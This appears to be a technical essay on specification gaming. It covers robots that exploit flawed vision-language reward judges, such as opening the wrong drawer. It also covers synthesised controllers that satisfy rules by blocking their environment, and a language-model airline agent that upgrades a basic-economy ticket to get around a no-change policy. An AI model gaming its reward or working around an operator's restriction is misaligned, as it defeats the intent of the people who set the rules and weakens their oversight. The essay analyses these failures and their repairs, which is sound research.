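Tracking probabilities works best when the network's errors are independent of one another. Nearby images look alike, so a network that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. With the rates above, a simple filter that treats each reading as new evidence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18 after every "yes". A proposition that starts with a probability of one in a thousand reaches 85% after three "yes" readings, even if all three come from the same misleading camera angle. Tracking probabilities also requires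 measuring the error rates on correctly labelled examples, and those rates may change once the robot behaves differently.

### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

Another reason repeated mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones is that a model can learn to exploit them during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies in which language models learn from automated judges, reports that when a judge wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage.

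Robots can exploit flaws in vision-language judges. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's judgement of success. The robot earned more reward as training went on but never completed the task.

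Robots can fool a neural network judge on more than one task. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots tried to learn 40 tasks from scratch with a model's scores as their only reward. They reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini. In most failures, the judge reported a lot of progress when the robot had made little. Newer models have since replaced both judges, and may be harder to fool.

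The most careful measurement comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They first trained it without a learned judge, then fine-tuned it with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against an instruction. As a control, they gave the same starting policy the same training with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They tested the results in simulation and on a real robot arm, with 120 real trials for each row of this table:

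| Reward used in fine-tuning | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

"Wrong drawer" means that the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. Fine-tuning with Robometer made both right-drawer and wrong-drawer outcomes more common, and on the real robot the wrong drawer became more common than the right one. Fine-tuning with a second judge, RoboReward-8B, produced much the same pattern in simulation.

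An engineer could easily have missed this, because the success rate rose and Robometer looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot accomplished very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. These cases made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

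Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the starting policy. If a run τ has probability π₀(τ) at the start and receives the score *r*(τ), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · e^(*r*(τ)/β)

where β controls the strength of the penalty. For a rough illustration, give every run the average score for its outcome and set β to 0.5:

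| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Neither | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% |

The calculated shares are close to the measured 27.4% and 25.0%. Runs with the wrong drawer become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because both score far above the failures they replace. With stronger optimisation, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring runs. In some further tests, runs with the wrong drawer scored highest, and the success rate fell.

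The formula also correctly predicted the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted in advance that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

### Repairing the judge

Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. Someone runs the starting policy between 120 and 512 times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. If the wrong-object runs score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine cases Luo and colleagues tried. It needs far fewer labels than judging all 5,040 training runs, but someone must know which kind of failure to look for.

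One repair needs no labels. After each run, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and sends them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer now earns nothing, because the new images show that drawer in its starting position. In simulation, the retrained robot opened the right drawer 31.3% of the time and the wrong one 16.0%, almost the same as when trained on the true outcome.

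This repair makes the vase problem worse. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the right drawer gets full marks, because the vase is whole again in the images that Robometer scores. Luo and colleagues tried a stricter rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, but it failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

Gumbsch and colleagues improve the judge by rewriting its instructions. A second vision-language model receives a few demonstrations and examples of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a better description of success. The method keeps a new description if it performs better on the demonstrations, and it penalizes false positives far more than false negatives. Robots trained with the improved judge did better than those trained with other vision-language judges. But the negative examples are the unfinished parts of good demonstrations. They can teach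 a judge that picking up a nut is not the same as assembling it, but they don't show a robot competently doing the wrong thing.

Another approach, which has some indirect support, is to train the judge on the robot's own behaviour, including its failures. Schroeder and colleagues trained a judge on successful videos and on versions with random movements or reversals added. Robots using this judge reached a 50% success rate on 24 of the 40 tasks, and when they failed, the judge usually detected the failure. A version trained only on expert demonstrations was much easier to exploit. Luo and colleagues trained a separate judge on the true outcomes of runs of a drawer task. Fine-tuning with this judge raised the success rate without making the robot choose the wrong drawer more often.

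Both judges stayed fixed while the robots learned. As a policy changes, it can reach states that the engineers have not seen and the judge was not trained on, so retraining the judge once might not be enough. Each further round needs new labels, and if a person has to supply them, a learned judge saves much less work.

A robot could instead ask a person when the judge's confidence is low. This works for blurry images and half-open drawers, but much less well for high-confidence errors. RoboReward-8B gave an average score of 0.95 to both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so a robot that asked only about middling scores would rarely ask about those failures. Robometer's averages for the two outcomes were 0.64 and 0.61, so a threshold high enough to catch most wrong-drawer failures would also send most successes to a person.

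Checking runs at random avoids this dependence on the judge. On the real robot trained with Robometer, 24.2% of runs ended with only the wrong drawer open, so someone who watched ten random runs would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Random checks are less useful for rare harms. If a robot breaks something in one run out of a thousand, someone who watches ten random runs will almost certainly miss it.

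### Predicates that nobody wrote

All of these methods judge conditions that a person or a language model has already put into words. Some planning systems also invent their own predicates, which are propositions with blanks for objects, such as "the robot is holding ___". *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that starts with a set of skills, such as stacking one object on another, and no predicates.

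It tries the skills and looks for two runs of the same skill, one successful and one not, that its current model can't tell apart. This can happen in two ways:

- The model predicted that both runs would succeed.
- Both runs produced the same changes in the facts that the model records.

Either case shows that a relevant fact is missing. Suppose the robot stacks a cup on a plate successfully, then fails because another cup is already there. SkillWrapper shows GPT-5 images from both runs and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them, such as "nothing is on ___". GPT-5 also judges whether the predicate is true in each image. SkillWrapper keeps a new predicate only if it helps explain the runs collected so far, which filters out some poor suggestions and some of GPT-5's misjudgements.

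The approach worked well in a simulated kitchen:

| Source of the predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5, asked for predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |

The large gap between the last two rows suggests that comparing successful and failed runs matters more than GPT-5's general knowledge. Yang and colleagues also used the system on two real robots.

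A learned predicate can capture a feature that nobody thought to name, as long as the feature affects whether a skill works. A broken vase usually doesn't affect the delivery robot's success, because the robot reaches the door whether it goes around the vase or through it. Since both runs succeed, SkillWrapper wouldn't add *broken* unless the damage made a skill fail, for example because the pieces jammed the robot's wheels.

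Other systems choose predicates in similar ways. *ExoPredicator* (2025) favours those that reduce the computation a planner needs to find plans like the successful demonstrations. RM-VLM's even stricter instructions limit its language model to conditions that the tasks mention directly, so a vase missing from the task description will also be missing from the vocabulary.

If a person's objection counted as a failure, SkillWrapper could compare a route the person accepted with one they objected to. A vision-language model might well notice the broken vase and propose a predicate for it. This would be quicker than teaching a robot arm a new feature by hand, but it would work only after a vase had been broken and someone had seen the damage and objected.

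A general predicate such as "something is damaged" might prevent even the first accident. This is probably the best case for learned predicates, since the specifier has to think of damage but not of every object that might be damaged. The predicate would not cover other kinds of harm, such as a cat escaping through an open door. It also depends on what the camera shows, so it stays false if the vase falls behind the robot. Schroeder and colleagues found that all the judges they examined missed brief events and performed poorly on objects only partly in view.

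## Controllers that satisfy a rule by making its condition false

A controller can get every proposition right and still defeat the specifier's intent, so better labels don't prevent this failure. It can happen when a rule has the form "if the environment behaves as expected, the system meets its guarantees". A controller can satisfy such a rule by making the "if" part false, whether or not the system meets its guarantees.

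*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a controller that makes a rule's condition false to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can work hard to win, or satisfy the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### Building a controller from a rule

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) traces the problem back to Church in the 1950s. The software treats synthesis as an endless game between the controller and its environment, which is everything the controller doesn't command. At each step, both players set their own signals. A strategy specifies the controller's move after any history, and it wins if the specification holds whatever the environment does. If a winning strategy exists,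 it becomes the controller; otherwise, the specification is *unrealizable*.

Many useful promises are impossible to keep in every environment, so specifiers add assumptions:

assumptions → promises

For linear temporal logic (LTL), synthesis can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a restricted form called GR(1), for which the effort grows only with the square of the number of states. Its core is

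(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ)

GF *p* means that *p* happens again and again forever, so the whole formula means "if every *p* keeps happening, then every *q* keeps happening".

### A server that never grants a request

The example that Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues use has two propositions, *r* for a request from the environment and *g* for a grant by the controller:

(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*)

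The new operator, W, is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the second event ever to happen. The formula means "if requests keep coming forever, and after each request no other request comes before a grant, then a grant follows every request at the next step".

A controller that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because it leaves the environment no way to meet both assumptions:

| What the environment does | Assumption that fails |
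|---|---|
| Makes no requests | Requests keep coming |
| Makes one request and waits for a grant | Requests keep coming |
| Makes one request, then another | No request follows another before a grant |

The controller could have met its guarantee by setting *g* at every step, since a grant would then follow every request, with or without the assumptions. A specifier who noticed this could delete the "if" part. But the formula as written is true either way, so it gives the synthesis software no basis for choosing the helpful controller. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show this by scoring the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within each column matters.

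| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Preferring kept promises | Preferring cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, promises kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, promises kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, promises broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, promises broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the server that never grants anything receives a request, it produces the outcome in the last row. Standard synthesis gives that outcome the top score, but the cooperative ranking puts it at the bottom.

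The standard scores also leave a controller free to do anything once an assumption has failed for an outside reason. Suppose an air traffic system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, it can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. The middle column's scores would give it a reason to keep serving planes if it could.

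GR(1) tools use a stricter reading of "if … then" that rules out the silent server in this example. The controller must keep any promise that it could break at a definite moment, at least until the environment breaks an assumption of the same kind. The silent server breaks "a grant at the next step" one step after the first request, when the environment has not broken any assumption. But the loophole returns if the specifier changes the promise to G(*r* → F *g*), "a grant follows every request sooner or later", because there is no definite moment at which the server breaks that promise.

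### A robot that parks in the obstacle's way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example in which deleting the assumptions would not work. A robot shares a small maze with a moving obstacle, which is really another robot:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and start | Passage | Robot's goal and start |

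Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the robot and the obstacle must both use the middle column to change rows. Each can move one cell at a time, and only into an empty cell. The robot must keep visiting both of its goals forever. This is impossible without an assumption about the obstacle, because the obstacle could stay in the middle column forever. The specifier therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting its own two goals.

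A sensible robot would let the obstacle cross first, then cross itself, and later do the same in the other direction. Majumdar and colleagues ran the problem through slugs, a standard GR(1) tool, and got a different strategy. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot drives into the obstacle's lower-left goal and stays there forever. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot parks in the passage. Either way, the obstacle can't keep visiting both its goals, so the assumption that it will is false and the robot never has to reach its own upper-left goal.

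The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for every size of this maze that they tried. The blocking controllers were also much smaller than the cooperative ones, with 10 states compared to 46 in the original maze and 397 compared to 14,259 in a maze 63 cells wide. Randour describes a general consensus that simple strategies are better because their controllers are cheaper to produce and maintain. Anyone who chose between the two controllers by size would pick the one that blocks the obstacle.

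### Ruling out strategies that block

Majumdar and colleagues also require that, whatever has happened so far, the environment still have some way to meet its recurring assumptions. They call a strategy that ensures this *non-conflicting*. The robot that waits its turn meets this requirement, but a robot parked forever on the obstacle's goal does not.

To find ordinary winning strategies, a GR(1) algorithm calculates the set of states from which the controller can win. It uses three nested loops, each of which enlarges or shrinks a set until the set stops changing. With one goal for each player, a state belongs to the winning set for one of three reasons:

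- The controller is at its goal and can stay within the winning set afterwards.
- The controller can force the game closer to its goal.
- The environment is not at its goal, and the controller can keep it away.

The last reason allows blocking. The new algorithm adds a fourth loop and accepts such a state only if some further moves could still bring the controller closer to its goal. The controller may then wait for the environment to act, but not in a position from which neither player can make progress. If the controller could keep reaching all its goals forever while the environment missed one of its own, the algorithm adds the missed goal to the controller's list.

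The extra loop doesn't change how the worst-case running time grows with the number of states, *n*. With *d* alternating loops, the time grows as a power of *n*, and the exponent is *d*/2 rounded up, so both three and four loops give *n*². In practice, the new algorithm was about 10 times slower on the original mazes. With 20 goals for each player, it took 201 seconds instead of 21. The slowdown is acceptable because the faster algorithm produced a robot that didn't do its job.

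Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also construct controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption (*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, 2024).

Another approach is to test the specification before building anything. The specifier swaps the players' roles and checks whether the environment could meet its assumptions whatever the controller did. If it could, no controller can make those assumptions false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The maze, for example, fails the test because the robot can park in the passage, even though a good strategy exists.

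The new algorithm can also miss a blockage if the model leaves something out. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the obstacle has reached the upper row and the robot is waiting in the lower half of the passage for the obstacle to move right. In the model, the obstacle is free to do so. But if it first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot is in the way. This is an ordinary vocabulary gap, because the model has no symbol for the battery.

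### Levels of cooperation

A controller can do better than leaving the environment a chance to meet its assumptions. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks controllers by what they ensure and what they leave possible. The ranking starts with seven statements, such as "the promises always hold" and "at every point, some continuation still meets the assumptions". These can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but many combinations are equivalent. Only 14 distinct levels remain after removing the one that every controller meets.

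Their example is a computer supplier that promises that if a customer's computer breaks, it will eventually either deliver a new one, or get the old one working and provide free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams on the way to the customer always clear, and that a technician who can get through will eventually fix the computer. The supplier can also block the road.

| What the supplier does | The promise | The assumptions |
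|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | Cannot come true once the computer breaks | Cannot hold |
| Blocks the road and sends printing supplies | Comes true if the computer recovers by itself | Cannot hold |
| Sends a technician with supplies and leaves the road open | Holds if the assumptions do | Can still hold |
| Delivers new computers and blocks the road | Always holds | Cannot hold |
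| Delivers new computers and leaves the road open | Always holds | Can still hold |

All five suppliers satisfy the original "if … then" rule. The last is the best, but neither the third nor the fourth naturally ranks above the other. One relies on the assumptions and respects them, while the other keeps its promise but obstructs everyone else on the road. If a controller has to choose between such levels, whoever writes the specification should say which is preferable.

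The synthesis method finds a controller that achieves the highest level available and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour later allows it. Unlike the non-conflicting algorithm, which is limited to GR(1), it accepts any LTL specification, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential, the same as for ordinary LTL synthesis.

### Whether a symbol is missing

Suppose one server never grants a request and another always grants each request at the next step. If the environment never makes a request, both servers produce the same trace, in which *r* and *g* are false forever, and the assumption "requests keep coming" fails. The environment could have met its assumptions with the second server but not with the first. An LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

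Adding a proposition *blocked*, meaning that the environment can no longer meet its assumptions, would not help, because the labelling function depends only on the state of the world, which is the same in both cases. The servers differ in what they would do if a request came. An engineer can work out from a finished controller's program whether it blocks the environment, but the synthesis software would need that information before the controller exists.

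The missing element is therefore better described as an operator than as a proposition. Some logics describe the whole tree of possible behaviours instead of one trace. In CTL*, for example, the requirement for the obstacle's lower-left goal is

AG EF home

or in words, "whatever has happened, some continuation still brings the obstacle home". Majumdar and colleagues point out that no alternative GR(1) formula can replace their requirement, and neither can any formula in a broader class that includes all of LTL.

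Of the three kinds of fault, this is closest to a formula error, since the symbols exist and have the right truth values. But correcting the formula within the same logic fixes only one case at a time. For instance, if the specifier required the robot to keep leaving the lower-left corner, the robot could park in the passage instead. The specifier could also describe a good strategy move by move, but that would mean doing the synthesis software's work by hand.

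### Checking for empty passes

Hardware engineers had met a related problem in model checking, in which software tests whether an existing design satisfies a formula. A design satisfies the rule "an acknowledgement eventually follows every request" if no request ever occurs. A formula that holds because its condition is never met holds *vacuously*. Theorems about polynomials with "odd coefficients" also held vacuously when no polynomial met the definition.

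According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

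The basic check replaces part of the formula with something impossible and runs the model checker again. For example, replacing "an acknowledgement eventually follows" with "false" turns the rule into G(request → false), which holds only if no request ever occurs. If the design still passes, the original result was not evidence that it acknowledges requests. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for a current verification tool, describes the same technique. The tool adds an assertion of "false" to the end of each rule, and if a rule still passes, no input reaches its end.

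This check would detect the silent server. If we replace "a grant follows every request" with "false", the formula holds only when the assumptions fail, which they always do with the silent server. The helpful server would not satisfy the altered formula, because some environments meet the assumptions.

However, the check only establishes that the environment has at least one way to meet its assumptions from the start. For example, a robot could leave the obstacle a single permitted route and park on its goal as soon as the obstacle deviates from it. This robot would pass the vacuity check but fail the stricter test that Majumdar and colleagues use.

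Under an early definition of vacuity, whether a result counts as vacuous can also depend on which propositions the model includes. This definition treats part of a formula as irrelevant if replacing it with any other formula never changes the result. Adding propositions to the model provides more formulas to try, so a result can stop counting as vacuous even though the design behaves the same. Gurfinkel and Chechik developed a definition that avoids this problem. Checking it takes a lot of computation in general, but for several useful classes of formula it takes no more than ordinary model checking.

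IBM's finding that vacuous passes always indicate a problem probably does not hold in general. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous result a problem. For example, a design may include a rule for a feature that is switched off in that version.

Synthesis starts without a design to check, so researchers look for vacuity in the specification itself. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that such faults are common and that removing the redundant parts sometimes made synthesis much faster. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) examined 79 specifications and found that the fault that lets a controller block its environment is also common.

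### What users notice

*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma’ayan and Maoz, 2023) followed 20 students through a semester of building controllers for robots and traffic lights. The students wrote 88 specifications and saved 599 versions of them. Of the specifications they committed, 12% were unrealizable. The students mentioned blocking less often than unrealizability, but it was harder to notice because a specification that allows blocking still produces a controller that appears finished, while an unrealizable one produces none. They often discovered the fault only after watching the controller run for some time.

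One team assumed that a robot's engine trouble would disappear in the same step that the robot reached its starting point. But the environment moves first at each step, so its move couldn't depend on whether the robot was about to arrive. The robot could therefore make the assumption false by returning to its starting point. The team found the mistake by rereading its simulation code and changed the assumption so that the repair came one step later. Another team asked the tool to show how its controller could block the environment and got a strategy with more than 150 states, which the students found impossible to follow.

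### Synthesis in 2025 and 2026

The standard definition of success still allows blocking. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), a controller that breaks a recurring guarantee loses only if the environment meets all of its own recurring assumptions. The robot parked on the obstacle's goal would still win, because it prevents the environment from meeting them. Methods that exclude such strategies have existed for years, but a user has to choose one.

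Other recent work changes where the assumptions come from, or what happens when they fail. The method in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (2025) generates its own assumptions, called prophecies, about how the controlled machine will behave. It can then solve the problem without first exploring every state of a particular machine.

*INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after the environment violates an assumption during operation. It deals with assumptions that can fail at a definite moment, such as a rule about where an object may move next. It would not detect the blocked obstacle in the maze, because the assumption there is that the obstacle keeps returning to its goals. However long the robot has been parked, a monitor that checks only the trace so far can't rule out that the obstacle will return to them later.

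## An airline agent that reached a forbidden change by permitted steps

Language-model agents can also get past a restriction by changing the fact that triggers it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 did this while acting as a customer-service agent for an imaginary airline. The airline did not allow changes to the flights on its cheapest tickets, so the model upgraded a customer's ticket and then changed the flights.

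The airline is part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that the company Sierra released in June 2025. A second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change database records. Its instructions are to be helpful and always follow the policy.

### The rules and the upgrade

The airline has three cabin classes: basic economy, economy and business. Its policy, printed in full in *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." On other reservations, the agent may change the flights but not the origin, destination or trip type. A separate clause lets any customer who hasn't started travelling change cabin, including customers in basic economy. The customer pays any increase in price and is refunded any decrease. The tools don't enforce the rule about changing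 flights, so the agent has to apply it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a distressed customer who wants to fly two days later. The model listed its options, noticed the clause about cabins, and concluded that upgrading first was "a legitimate path within the policy".

| Action | Cabin on record beforehand | Permitted by the policy's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the flights immediately | Basic economy | No |
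| Upgrade to economy | Basic economy | Yes |
| Change the flights after the upgrade | Economy | Yes |

The benchmark's correct answer was a refusal. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task requires the agent either to refuse or to make the correct change, and that the agent passes only if both the final database and what it told the customer are right. The agent failed this task because it changed a database that should have stayed the same.

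Anthropic writes in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, that the model also treated cancelling and rebooking a flight as different from changing it. The company thinks empathy drove this behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to reschedule a trip after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

Anthropic judges the upgrade differently in its two documents. In the announcement, it calls the upgrade insightful and legitimate, but concedes that similar cleverness could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. In the system card, it describes the upgrade as reaching an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent.

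### The fare the customer originally bought

The restriction can be written in temporal logic as

G(change → ¬basic)

where *change* is true when the agent changes the flights and *basic* is true while the cabin on record is basic economy. The upgrade makes *basic* false, so the later change satisfies the formula.

If the airline meant the restriction to survive an upgrade, it could have used

G(basic → G ¬change)

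or in words, "once a reservation has been in basic economy, nobody may change its flights". This needs no new symbol, so within a single conversation the fault is a formula error.

But suppose the customer upgraded last week and calls today. The agent finds an economy reservation, and *basic* is false throughout the conversation, so both formulas permit the change. This case is a vocabulary gap, because the airline would need another proposition, such as *bought_as_basic*, to forbid the change. The policy lists the flights, passengers, payment methods, baggage and time of booking among the contents of a reservation, but not the original fare class.

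The same missing fact makes another rule unclear. The policy lets customers cancel a "business flight". *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) points out that this could mean a flight booked in business class or one upgraded to it later. Cao, who works at the travel-technology company Amadeus, found 15 places in the airline policy where an agent could defend more than one action.

### What Anthropic and Sierra changed

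When Anthropic explicitly told the model that the airline wanted to prevent every way of changing a flight, including indirect ones, the model stopped using the workaround. The system card gives no figures for this test. It recommends that companies write more precise policies when they care about the outcome and not only the method.

The company also corrected the airline tasks and sent its fixes to Sierra:

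| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. The corrections covered several kinds of error, so the workaround doesn't account for the whole improvement. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was correcting a test on which its own model had done badly. But others found faults in the airline tasks of the original τ-bench too. *SABER* (2025), an audit by Amazon, reported contradictory booking policies, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that version keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks.

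Sierra released a revised benchmark, τ³-bench, in March 2026. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and contributions from users, including several from Anthropic. Cao compared the old and new versions and found that Sierra had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy as it was. Two of the revised tasks depend on whether an agent may change the flights after an upgrade. The correct answer is now yes in task 32 and no in task 45. Sierra settled each task by changing the simulated customer's instructions.

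These revisions make the scores for those two tasks more consistent, but they don't establish what an agent should do for the next customer. Cao recommends adding a clarifying sentence to the policy, which would settle the question for every task. If that sentence made the restriction permanent, the reservation would also have to record the original fare.

Researchers have since trained models on tasks in which the workaround is the right answer. In an example from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted a cheaper nonstop flight. One agent decided the upgrade would exceed the customer's budget and transferred them to a human. With better advice, the agent upgraded the ticket and changed the flight, and the cheaper flight saved more than the upgrade cost. A year earlier, Anthropic's model had failed its task for taking the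 same two steps.

### The customer's case and the airline's

The customer has a good argument. The airline wrote both clauses, explicitly extended cabin changes to basic economy and set a price for them. Someone who pays that price gets an economy ticket, and economy tickets allow changes. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that wrote them. Refusing would also have left a distressed customer worse off because of a restriction that may not have applied to upgraded tickets.

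The airline can reply that it sells cheap, inflexible tickets for a reason. Suppose basic economy costs $140 and economy costs $200, and a traveller thinks there is a 20% chance that their plans will change. If the restriction is permanent, a traveller who wants flexibility must pay $200 upfront. If an upgrade removes it, the traveller can buy the cheap ticket and pay the other $60 only if their plans change, for an average of $140 + 0.2 × $60 = $152. The airline then receives $48 less on average than if the traveller had bought economy. Its loss would be smaller if upgrades became more expensive as departure approached.

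The argument that the customer paid for the upgrade also has a weakness, because the customer might get most or all of that money back. The system card mentions that the customer could return to the cheaper cabin after changing the flights, and the policy promises a refund when a cabin change lowers the price. If customers can get the flexibility of an economy ticket this way for little or nothing, it is hard to see why the airline would sell a restricted fare at all.

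The upgrade's legitimacy therefore depends on what the airline was trying to achieve, which the policy doesn't explain. A human employee could ask a supervisor. The agent's instructions allowed it to transfer a customer to a person only for requests it could not handle itself, and it had found a way to handle this one.

Upgrading the cabin and changing the flights seems a reasonable reading of the policy, especially if the customer keeps the more expensive cabin. The benchmark should have accepted this as well as refusal. But the model's reasoning is still a concern, because it looked for a permitted way to do what the customer wanted without first considering whether the airline would object.

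### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from its *penumbra* of debatable cases. In the penumbra, a judge has to look beyond the word to other things, such as the rule's aims.

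Lon Fuller replied the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that a rule's purpose matters even when its words clearly apply. He asked whether Hart's rule would forbid a group of patriots from mounting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but most people would want to know the rule's purpose before deciding.

In another of Fuller's examples, which is closer to the airline case, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the waiting passenger has broken the rule as written, although it was presumably meant to stop people like the man with the blanket. If the airline meant its restriction to be permanent, a customer who upgrades before changing flights resembles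 the man with the blanket.

Hart would place a ticket still in basic economy in the core of the airline's rule, and one upgraded a minute ago in the penumbra. Fuller would ask about the rule's purpose in both cases, but that helps the agent only if it can find out what the purpose is. The upgrade largely satisfies the purpose if the airline wants to be paid for flexibility, but defeats it if the airline wants people who need flexibility to buy an economy ticket from the start.

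Frederick Schauer defended following rules even when they fit a case badly. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some further justification, so it will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should. But if officials set a rule aside whenever its justification favours a different result, they are deciding by the justification alone and the rule adds nothing. Following the rule makes decisions more predictable and limits the damage done by officials with poor judgement.

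Schauer's argument supports both sides here. Customers can plan around rules that mean what they appear to mean, so the airline should not add an unwritten restriction after a customer has relied on the written ones. But predictability also requires the agent to read the rules the same way for everyone. Anthropic's account suggests sympathy led the model to look for a workaround. If it searches harder for distressed customers than for calm ones, two people with identical tickets will get different answers.

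### Experiments on letter and purpose

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tests language models with stories adapted from research on people. In one, a rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both the wording and the purpose of the rule, someone in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, and someone with clean bare feet violates neither. In other stories, a person obeys the wording but defeats the purpose, as someone with muddy bare feet would in the apartment.

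Experiments of this kind have found that people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose. Earlier work with language models found that the models' judgements correlate very highly with people's, though one model's answers vary less than those of a group of people. These results don't transfer directly to the airline case, because the stories used in the experiments state each rule's purpose and the airline's policy does not.

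Cao's study shows what happens when the purpose is missing. He ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the 50 original airline tasks, for a total of 600 runs. All three models are older than today's best. The table gives the number of successful runs out of four on the tasks closest to the Anthropic case:

| Task | What the policy left open | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
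|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Changing flights after an upgrade | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | Changing flights after an upgrade | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 13 | Cancelling and rebooking instead of changing | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 29 | Cancelling and rebooking instead of changing | 0 | 2 | 3 |

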